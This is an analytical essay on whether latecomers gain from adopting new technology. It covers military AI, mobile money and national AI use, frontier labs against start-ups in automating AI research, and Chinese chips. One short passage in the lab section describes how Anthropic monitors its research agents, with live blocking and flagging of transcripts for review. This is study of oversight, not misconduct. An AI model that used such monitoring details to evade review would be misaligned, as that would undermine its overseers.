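The aircraft carrier required much more reorganisation than the Dreadnought. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz explains that Britain invented the carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a source of aircraft to help battleships aim. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and realised that a carrier could attack on its own as a mobile airfield. Britain lost the naval lead it had kept with the Dreadnought.

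Attachment to battleships may not fully explain this, because the Royal Navy had also lost control of its aircraft to the new Royal Air Force in 1918. Being new to carriers also did not guarantee success with them. The Soviet Union tried for decades to develop carrier warfare and failed.

How easily an organisation can change is also difficult to measure before it has tried. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups to explain why some, such as al-Qaeda, adopted suicide bombing while older ones, such as the Provisional IRA, did not. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF replied that size was a better measure of flexibility than age. The choice of measure matters for latecomers because a young force can also be very large.

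### Applying the theory to military research

Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine because it can improve many weapons but is not itself a weapon. He expects military AI to spread quickly if it is similar to what companies sell, and slowly if it depends on secret military research or on more computing power than most countries can afford. Automated military research partly fits both cases. An engineer can design a drone with a commercial or open-weight model, but testing a missile or a submarine requires ranges, instruments and classified data that few countries have.

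How much reorganisation is needed depends on what the research produces. Horowitz contrasts two American projects. Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, was fairly easy to accept because it threatened nobody's position. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot, was more disruptive, and the military did not fund its production. Automated research that improved existing aircraft would be about as easy to accept as Maven. If it produced designs that replaced pilots, the laboratory might readily adopt AI while the air force rejected the designs.

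Horowitz also expects AI to attract rich countries with small populations, such as Australia and Israel, because it lets them replace scarce soldiers with equipment. The same labour-saving argument gives some leaders a reason to adopt early.

### China, Ukraine and the United States

Axios' *China is playing next-generation leapfrog with the West* (2019) reported the view that China's armed forces would gain from "the advantage of being behind". On this view, American forces would keep improving the ships and aircraft that had made them dominant, while China moved faster into robots and autonomous weapons. William Carter, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, objected that China had problems with data and manufacturing, and that its military would resist changes to its power structures.

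Since then, China has invested heavily in the same kinds of ships as the United States. In 2000 the US Navy had 100 more major ships than China's, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*. China's navy now has more ships than the US Navy. Its third carrier, the Fujian, entered service in November 2025 with electromagnetic catapults for launching aircraft. China had never put a carrier with steam catapults into service, while most American carriers still use them. Skipping steam was a benefit of starting late, but China was not the first to adopt electromagnetic catapults, since the United States had commissioned its first carrier with them in 2017.

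China's military also has established suppliers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Private companies and civilian universities won many of the contracts, but the traditional defence sector still led. This hardly supports the idea that China adopts military AI quickly because it has little legacy.

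Ukraine offers better evidence of fast adoption. It created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024, and its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. The US Army was acquiring about 50,000 drones a year, its secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told Reuters that November. American procedures probably explain part of the difference. In July 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, withdrew several restrictions on small drones and allowed colonels to buy them directly.

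Ukraine was fighting for survival and short of artillery shells, so it needed cheap drones far more urgently than the United States did. It had also inherited many weapons and factories from the Soviet Union. Russia, which had inherited even more, also produced drones in huge numbers, and in 2024 it was the first to make wide use of drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot stop. The war is a better explanation for both countries' speed than a lack of old weapons and factories.

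### Fielding weapons and automating research

These figures show how fast armed forces bought and used weapons, not how much they automated the research behind them. A workshop can redesign a drone every few weeks without AI if soldiers quickly report what went wrong, and a laboratory can automate much of its research and then wait years for anyone to buy the result.

Slow procedures also reduce the benefit of automated research, by Amdahl's law. Suppose an American drone takes ten years to reach service, with two for design and eight for testing, budgeting and purchasing. A Ukrainian drone takes ten months, half of it for design. If AI makes design ten times faster, the American programme takes 8.2 years, which is about 1.2 times as fast, and the Ukrainian one takes 5.5 months, about 1.8 times as fast. Ukraine would gain more from the same tool even if the Americans adopted it first.

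There is little public evidence about which armed forces have automated most of their research. Under its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon aims to give its staff new models within 30 days of public release. One of the strategy's projects, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons in hours instead of years. These are goals, but they suggest the United States is not ignoring automated research to protect its older programmes.

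American weapons laboratories also have good access to leading models. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for researchers from the three national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. Those laboratories have records from more than 1,000 nuclear tests, compared with 45 for China. A latecomer could not easily reproduce those records, and AI may make them more useful.

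Ukraine has built up a different kind of data during the war. By December 2024 a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of drone footage, which developers can use to train AI to recognise targets. Ukraine may therefore have an advantage in drone research, while the United States keeps its advantage in nuclear weapons research.

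## Countries without older infrastructure: mobile money and AI use

Ukraine and China both had large defence industries to build on. Many poorer countries have inherited far less, which can be an advantage. The usual example is mobile phones in Africa, where countries with few telephone lines went straight to mobile networks. In Kenya, which also had few bank branches, paying by phone became routine years before it did in most rich countries.

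### M-Pesa

Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, launched the payment service M-Pesa in March 2007. A customer registers with an agent, usually a shopkeeper, and hands over cash. The agent credits the same amount to an account linked to the customer's SIM card. The customer can then send money to another phone through a simple menu, and the recipient can collect the cash from any agent. Safaricom charges fees and keeps customers' money in trust at ordinary banks. Before M-Pesa, a worker in Nairobi who wanted to send money to a village often had to give cash to a bus driver or a friend.

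About 70% of Kenyan households had adopted M-Pesa within four years, according to William Jack and Tavneet Suri in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (2014). They found that households without M-Pesa cut their consumption by about 7% after a shock such as an illness or a failed harvest. Households with M-Pesa did not clearly reduce their consumption, partly because friends and relatives could send help.

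In *The Long-run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016), Suri and Jack compared the 2014 circumstances of households that had gained many nearby M-Pesa agents between 2008 and 2010 with those of households that had gained few. They estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of Kenya's total, out of poverty and had led about 185,000 women to move into business or retail as their main work. The method assumes that agents did not simply choose places that were about to prosper. Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019) objected that the study took too little account of failed businesses, debt and the trade that new shops took from old ones.

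Only about a fifth of Kenyan adults used a bank in 2006, so M-Pesa had little to compete with. In South Africa, where bank accounts were much more common, the operator Vodacom launched M-Pesa in 2010 and closed it in 2016 for lack of customers. This fits the idea that an older system slows the adoption of a new one.

Mobile money needed more than a shortage of banks to spread quickly. A payment service is worth joining only if other people use it, and Safaricom already had most of Kenya's mobile customers and a network of airtime dealers who could become agents. Kenya's central bank also let Safaricom start the service without a banking licence. Nigeria also had many people without bank accounts, but for years its central bank kept mobile operators from running such services themselves, and mobile money spread much more slowly there.

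Kenya adopted mobile money early but relied on foreign technology. Foreign companies made the phones and network equipment. Vodafone, the British company that part-owned Safaricom, developed M-Pesa, whose servers were in Germany until 2015. Of the three claims about latecomers, M-Pesa is good evidence for early adoption but provides little evidence about catching up or overtaking in technology.

### Faster arrival and lighter use

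Kenya's heavy use of mobile money is also unusual. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) studies how 25 technologies spread through more than 130 countries over two centuries. It separates how long a technology took to arrive in a country from how intensively people there eventually used it.

The average delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was about 120 years for steam and motor ships, 50 for telephones, 15 for mobile phones and less than 10 for the internet. Poor countries used to wait much longer than rich ones. That gap has shrunk, but the gap in how much of a technology each country ends up using per person has grown. For example, an older machine might have reached a poor country fifty years after a rich one and eventually become half as common per person, while a newer machine might arrive only ten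 years later but end up a quarter as common.

In a 2013 version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri calculated that these two trends could account for 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. Early arrival is therefore a weak sign that a country will catch up. AI chatbots reached most of the world almost at once, so it is more useful to compare how much people use them than when they arrived.

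### AI use by country

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product in a given period. It starts from anonymous data on its own products and adjusts for differences in devices and internet access. The table combines Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with second-quarter figures from a Thai news report, RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026). South Korea's second-quarter figure comes from Nam's *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (2026). The "Global North" means rich industrial countries, including South Korea and Japan.

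| | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |

The gap in AI use between North and South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But use grew at almost the same relative rate in both, by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South. Neither measure shows latecomers catching up. The South's share in mid-2026 was still well below the 22.9% that the North had reached a year earlier.

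Income predicts AI use fairly well. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes Microsoft's method for measuring AI use, found a strong correlation between use and GDP. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) examined a million conversations with Claude and found that 1% more income per working-age person went with about 0.7% more use. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person.

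Some countries use AI more than their income would suggest. The United States leads in making AI and is richer per head than the United Arab Emirates, France, Spain or South Korea, but a smaller share of its people use AI than in these latecomers. It ranked 21st in Microsoft's list in early 2026, with 31.3% of people using AI. The latecomers ahead of it already had plenty of infrastructure, however. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the top countries' position to early investment in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government use of AI.

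The ranking also depends on the measure. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. The United States scored 3.62 and France 1.94, the reverse of their order in Microsoft's data. Israel came first with 7, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Software development is the most common use of Claude, so this index may be closer to research work than a count of everyone who has tried a chatbot, though neither measures automated research directly.

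The top of Microsoft's list is fairly stable. *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) reports that the Emirates are extending their lead over Singapore. Countries lower down have moved more. South Korea rose from 18th in late 2025 to 12th by the second quarter of 2026, and Saudi Arabia rose from 30th to 25th in a single quarter. Twelve of the fifteen countries where AI use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026 were in Asia, including Thailand, Japan, Mongolia and Laos.

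Microsoft thinks better support for Asian languages is one reason. On a widely used test of general knowledge, an OpenAI model from 2023 scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English. For a 2024 model, the gap was 9 points. A country can gain from such spillovers without doing any AI research. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026) used web traffic instead of Microsoft's data and also found rapid growth in Japan, where the share of people visiting the main chatbots more than doubled during 2025.

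Anthropic (2026) compared Claude use in August and November 2025 and found no sign that the gap between low-use and high-use countries was narrowing or widening. American states were converging fast enough to reach equal use per person within two to five years, though three months is a short period for such a forecast. Still, one would expect AI to spread more evenly among states than among countries, because states share a language and have similar electricity and internet access.

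One finding suggests that latecomers might use AI more fully. Appel and colleagues found that people in low-use countries were more likely than those in high-use countries to hand Claude a whole task instead of working through it together. The difference remained after they adjusted for the kinds of task in each country. They suggest that early users everywhere may prefer to delegate, in which case the difference would fade as more people took up AI.

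### Ding's theory and the argument about China

China is largely missing from these comparisons. Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and Mollins and colleagues counted visits only to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. China's internet agency, CNNIC, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 37% of the population, but its method is too different from Microsoft's to compare the figures directly.

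Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain economic leadership by spreading a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, across the economy. Being the first to invent it, or dominating the industry that makes it, matters less. Each industry has to adapt the technology to its own work, which takes decades and many competent engineers. Countries that train engineers widely and connect universities with companies therefore benefit more.

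Ding's cases include Germany, which led in chemicals before the First World War while the United States spread new machine tools through more of its industry. Japan later led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States used computers more widely. Ding's theory implies that Samsung's success in memory chips benefited Korea less than the spread of computing through the rest of its economy. The theory also makes Abramovitz's vague idea of social capability more specific, since the number of engineers can be measured.

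A latecomer could do well under this theory, because it can spread what others invent. Ding (2023) accepted in testimony to the US Senate, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, that backwardness sometimes helps a country adopt technology faster than the pioneer, but thought China was poor at spreading technology. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations ranking, into those about inventing and those about spreading. China's average rank was 13.8 for inventing, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 for spreading, against America's 26.9.

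Ding also noted that over 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, more than twice the Chinese share. China had 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 in the United States. Ding acknowledged exceptions such as mobile payments, which China, like Kenya, had adopted quickly.

Most of these figures date from 2017 to 2021, and some of the weaknesses have since shrunk or disappeared. Ding described Chinese factories as slow to adopt robots, but the International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, 54% of the world total. Ding's judgement that Chinese language models were years behind American ones is also out of date.

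In a working paper, Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire give a different account of China's policy. They argue, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, that China's main aim is to spread AI through factories, robots and logistics, while American companies concentrate on better models and office work. The Chinese state invests through more than 2,000 funds, and local governments turn national targets into orders of their own. The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring it into the local car industry. UBTECH's plant there reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

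This is good evidence that China is trying to fix the problem Ding described, but weaker evidence that it has succeeded, since a subsidised plant's output of a thousand robots does not show how many car makers find them useful. Chen and Rithmire themselves note that AI use is still concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai and that heavy investment has strained public finances. Settling the argument would require figures on how many ordinary Chinese firms use AI in production and how much they gain.

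### When missing infrastructure helps

Lacking an older system helps a country adopt technology that replaces it, but hinders the adoption of technology that depends on it. Kenya had few bank branches, but it did have the mobile network that M-Pesa needed to take their place. AI needs electricity, an internet connection and computers. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use it.

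Microsoft's figures allow a rough estimate of how much internet access contributes to the gap in AI use. About 90% of people in the Global North are online, compared with 66% in the Global South. Dividing AI use in early 2026 by these shares gives about 31 AI users for every 100 people online in the North and 23 in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and the same share of its people online used AI as now, its AI use would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing nearly half the gap. This is probably too optimistic, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and would use AI less. In South Africa, where M-Pesa failed, AI use had reached 23.1% by early 2026, according to IT-Online, well above the average for the South.

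Unlike using a chatbot, automating research takes a lot of compute and, outside software, also instruments, data and people who know which problems are worth working on. Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI* puts Africa's shares of the world's data-centre capacity and AI research output each below 1%. A university in Nairobi can rent computers abroad or run an open-weight model, but it still needs a physical laboratory for chemistry research.

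A shortage of researchers could still encourage early adoption. Japanese mills chose ring spinning partly because they had few skilled mule spinners, and a country with few statisticians or programmers has a similar reason to use AI for that work. AI is most likely to help where a small group of capable researchers lacks assistants, but without such researchers nobody can judge what it produces.

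The Brookings essay argues that Africa's greatest risk is adopting AI too early. It describes a hospital in Gabon that still keeps its patient register by hand, and recommends building digital records, payment systems and identity schemes before automating. It also warns of the risk to jobs in places such as Kenyan call centres, since nearly 12 million Africans enter the labour market each year and only about 3 million formal jobs are created. It argues that countries that wait can write rules before AI spreads and avoid others' mistakes. Its example of a successful latecomer is Pix, a Brazilian payment system with over 160 million users.

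There is a strong case for building electricity, connections and records whatever happens with AI, but a weaker one for holding AI back until they are ready. AI can now read handwriting, so it might help that hospital digitise its register. Pix is also an odd example for countries with little infrastructure, because it connected banks that Brazil already had. A country that only waits does not learn how to use the technology, which is why a small pilot did better than waiting in both cases worked through earlier from Tewari's model. Brookings does recommend pilots as part of its sequence. M-Pesa began as a pilot in which Kenyans repaid small loans by phone, and its developers changed the plan after they saw customers using it to send money to each other.

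## Leading AI laboratories and new start-ups

Leading AI laboratories have the researchers and computing power that most African universities lack. They also have large codebases, established procedures and products to protect, which could slow their adoption of automated research and put start-ups ahead. What Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their own work suggests that they have not been slowed much.

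### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. It appeared days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

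Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale of 0 to 5 to measure AI's share of the research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

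In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work (level 4), up from under 1% in February. At that level, it did most of each task while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work was at the "AI collaborates" level or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

A sample of real tasks is better evidence than a survey asking staff whether AI helps them. But Claude rated its own contribution, and written records probably capture what an agent did more fully than what a researcher worked out without writing it down. People could check the ratings by grading a few hundred of the tasks themselves. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like these.

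### Code, experiments and research judgement

Anthropic had already published other evidence in June 2026. The table shows how some of its measures changed.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | a few per cent, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Average speed-up of a small training program | about 3 times, May 2025 | about 52 times, April 2026 |
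| Claude's next research step judged better than the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

The speed-up comes from a test that Anthropic runs whenever it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The test resembles a small research project, except that Claude doesn't choose the goal or how to measure success.

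Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude or the researcher had made the better suggestion. It preferred Claude's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for a model five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the 64% does not mean that Claude usually has better judgement than a researcher. The rise from 51% is more informative, because both models faced the same kind of difficult choice.

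Anthropic also had a group of agents work on how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's score and the score the stronger model would reach if trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

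It is much less clear how much this speeds up research. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also warns that code output is hard to translate into research output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to do so by assuming the new code was as good and concise as the old. Under several standard economic models, researchers would then be more than twice as productive, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

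In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.

The Decoder reports that human review now limits the pace of automated research, and Anthropic has automated much of that review too. In August 2026 its agents made more than a billion decisions, and a live monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, and about 50 of those go to a person. A start-up would have far fewer transcripts but also fewer people to check them.

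### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

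METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'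 are.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration in progress. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress would therefore be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it. If the pace rose only to 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3 times.

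Most of this gain came from AI helping researchers. According to a summary by Globaia, AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Outsiders therefore cannot check the withheld evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

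Anthropic also expressed less certainty about its estimate in private. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gives a central estimate just below two and allows that the real figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

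Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence suggests that it believes it can keep rivals from learning valuable lessons, unlike the firms in the model of Brezis and colleagues. It therefore has less reason than those firms to delay adoption.

Anthropic's acceleration may also have a simpler explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts begun that year, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that acceleration to coding agents, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's acceleration came about a year later and was of similar size, so it could be a delayed effect of the same technique. METR's view that other causes played a large part in late 2025 is consistent with this,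 but the argument fits the evidence from later in 2026 less well, because the agents were far better by then.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic was a latecomer that caught up with OpenAI and then overtook it by benefiting later from a technique that OpenAI had used first. This is a different advantage from adopting automated research early.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually follow. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, when the model learns to solve problems and be a useful assistant.

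OpenAI's chief scientist disclosed the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that the models had not trained on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026). At a loss of about 0.76, models began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% at a loss of 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

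*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the data from 13 of these models for METR. It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since then, by about 0.156 a year.

Automated research could have contributed. Pachocki reports that AI has begun to supply ideas for pretraining and thinks a flood of advances could follow as early as 2027. But gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to where the curve bends. OpenAI could then have made quick gains by applying the accumulated research and using computing power it had previously been unable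 to use well.

This explanation fits the timing well and requires no contribution from AI, though agents may still have helped OpenAI find the problem or test the fixes. The loss curve does not show whether they did, because it measures only how good each model was.

A fall in loss also does not translate directly into more capable systems. General capability indexes show no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers, in a note of 5 December 2026, hypothesized that models differ in how well they use long outputs. A model that is much better at predicting text may therefore gain less than expected when it can reason at length.

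### Why leaders could automate first

Leading AI companies make their own tools and can use them before anyone else, whereas Lancashire's mill owners bought their spinning machines from manufacturers that sold to everyone. Anthropic's chart of code output marks the date when its staff gained access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate that the company was moving at 1.7 times the old pace rose to 1.9 when METR included the newest internal models.

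Even a short period of early access can be valuable. Anthropic reports that the length of task that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, staff who get each new model two months early can delegate tasks about 40% longer than customers can. Many outsiders adopt the tools quickly once they are released. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. But by the time a start-up has learned to use one model well, the developer may already be using the next.

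Leading labs can also run far more copies of their models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, roughly estimates that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. The gap would be smaller for a start-up with investors, but probably still large.

Past work also gives leaders an advantage because it shows them where their models fail. Anthropic could test Claude's research judgement on 129 wrong turns only because it had records of many research sessions in which people had used Claude. A new start-up has few such records, and its model supplier may know the model's weaknesses better than the start-up does.

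The four conditions for overtaking mostly do not hold between leading laboratories and start-ups. Both hire the same people, so there is no large wage gap, and their experience is still useful. AI-written code did look worse at first. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. But output per engineer had begun to rise during 2025, so the company was adopting the method while it still looked inferior. Managers may have accepted somewhat worse code because they got so much more of it, or because they expected the next model to improve it.

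Claude has become better at choosing the next research step, which could eventually make researchers' experience less valuable. The remaining condition, that AI-automated research eventually becomes much more productive, probably holds, but it gives leaders and latecomers the same reason to adopt.

### Start-ups with little legacy

Some researchers have left established organisations to found companies whose main purpose is to automate research. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini launched Ricursive Intelligence in December 2025 to use AI to design the chips that AI runs on. Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which aims to automate AI research itself. Liam Fedus, formerly a vice-president of research at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, formerly at Google DeepMind, started Periodic Labs in 2025 to combine AI with automated laboratories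 for physics and materials science.

The founders, Goldie and Mirhoseini, had already led the development of AlphaChip, an AI system that Google used to lay out parts of several generations of its AI chips. Other researchers have disputed how much better it was than existing methods. AlphaChip is also stronger evidence of what the founders could do with Google's engineers, chip designs and compute than of what a small company can do without them.

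Founders who have worked at a leading AI laboratory give a start-up much of the absorptive capacity that a latecomer normally lacks. They can recognise a good result in a paper and know which failed experiments are not worth repeating. But they cannot take their former employer's code or confidential records with them, and some of what they know is useful only at that laboratory.

A start-up also has to raise money for compute. Ricursive Intelligence announced $300 million of funding in January 2026, and Periodic Labs had begun with the same amount. If a company spent all of this on renting AI chips at $3 an hour each, it could run about 11,400 for a year. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would have access to up to a million of Google's AI chips. The two kinds of chip may differ in power, but the start-up would have roughly a hundredth as many. By the estimate that Pistillo and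 colleagues cite, even the world's most brilliant staff would probably fall short of today's progress at that ratio.

Start-ups can spend less by working on problems that need less compute. A company that designs chips or runs materials experiments does not have to train the largest models, and can rent a leading laboratory's model or download an open-weight one. In materials research, a firm that builds its laboratory around robots may well automate more of its work than an established chemical company does. But a start-up that wants to improve the most advanced AI models has to compete with the leading laboratories in the area where those laboratories are strongest.

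Small companies may still hand over more of their work to agents. A team of ten can quickly agree to let agents merge code without human review, while a company with millions of customers has to consider how a mistake would affect them. Adopting early would not necessarily help the small company catch up, because the larger one can run many more agents on the work it has automated.

### Comparing leaders with start-ups

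Testing whether start-ups automate sooner would require comparable figures for both groups. Anthropic's 26% reflects the mix of work at Anthropic, and a start-up with a different mix could have a higher share while using AI in the same way. For example, a laboratory might have 100 equally important tasks, 30 of which involve very large training runs. If AI leads 26 of the other 70 tasks and none of the 30, it leads 26% of the total. A start-up that rents its models has no large training runs. If it has the same other 70 tasks and AI leads the same 26, the AI-led share is 37%.

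The dates of the figures also matter, because Claude's share at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A start-up's figure from November 2026 would be weak evidence of whether it had been ahead of Anthropic in August. Loss curves are also hard to compare, because OpenAI measures its models on its own code, and another company's code may be easier or harder to predict.

A fair test would have outside raters assess a laboratory and several start-ups against the same list of tasks in the same month, and then repeat the assessment. It would also have to record how much compute each organisation used. A five-person company whose agents lead 60% of its work might be further ahead than Anthropic in automating research and development, or it might be leaving the hardest work to the company that supplies its model.

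## Chinese AI developers and home-made chips

US export controls limit what Nvidia may sell in China, so Chinese AI developers often cannot rent as many of its best chips as they can pay for, whereas American start-ups can. Some Chinese developers now run their models on chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, for which much less software exists. In 2026 several reported that AI agents had written or improved software for these chips. This is useful evidence of how latecomers automate research, though most of it comes from the companies themselves.

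### Nvidia's software as an asset

To run an AI model, a chip needs kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Engineers tailor each kernel to the chip's design. Larger programs called frameworks coordinate the work. Megatron-LM, Nvidia's framework for training large models, divides the calculations among many chips.

Nvidia and its customers have been writing and correcting such software for nearly two decades. This legacy is an advantage, because anyone who buys an Nvidia chip gets working programs and can hire people who know them. A company that buys a different chip may have to write kernels itself and find out how the chip behaves. The Chinese developer Zhipu had this problem, according to APPSO's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM*. Its chips also had limited memory and limited capacity for exchanging data.

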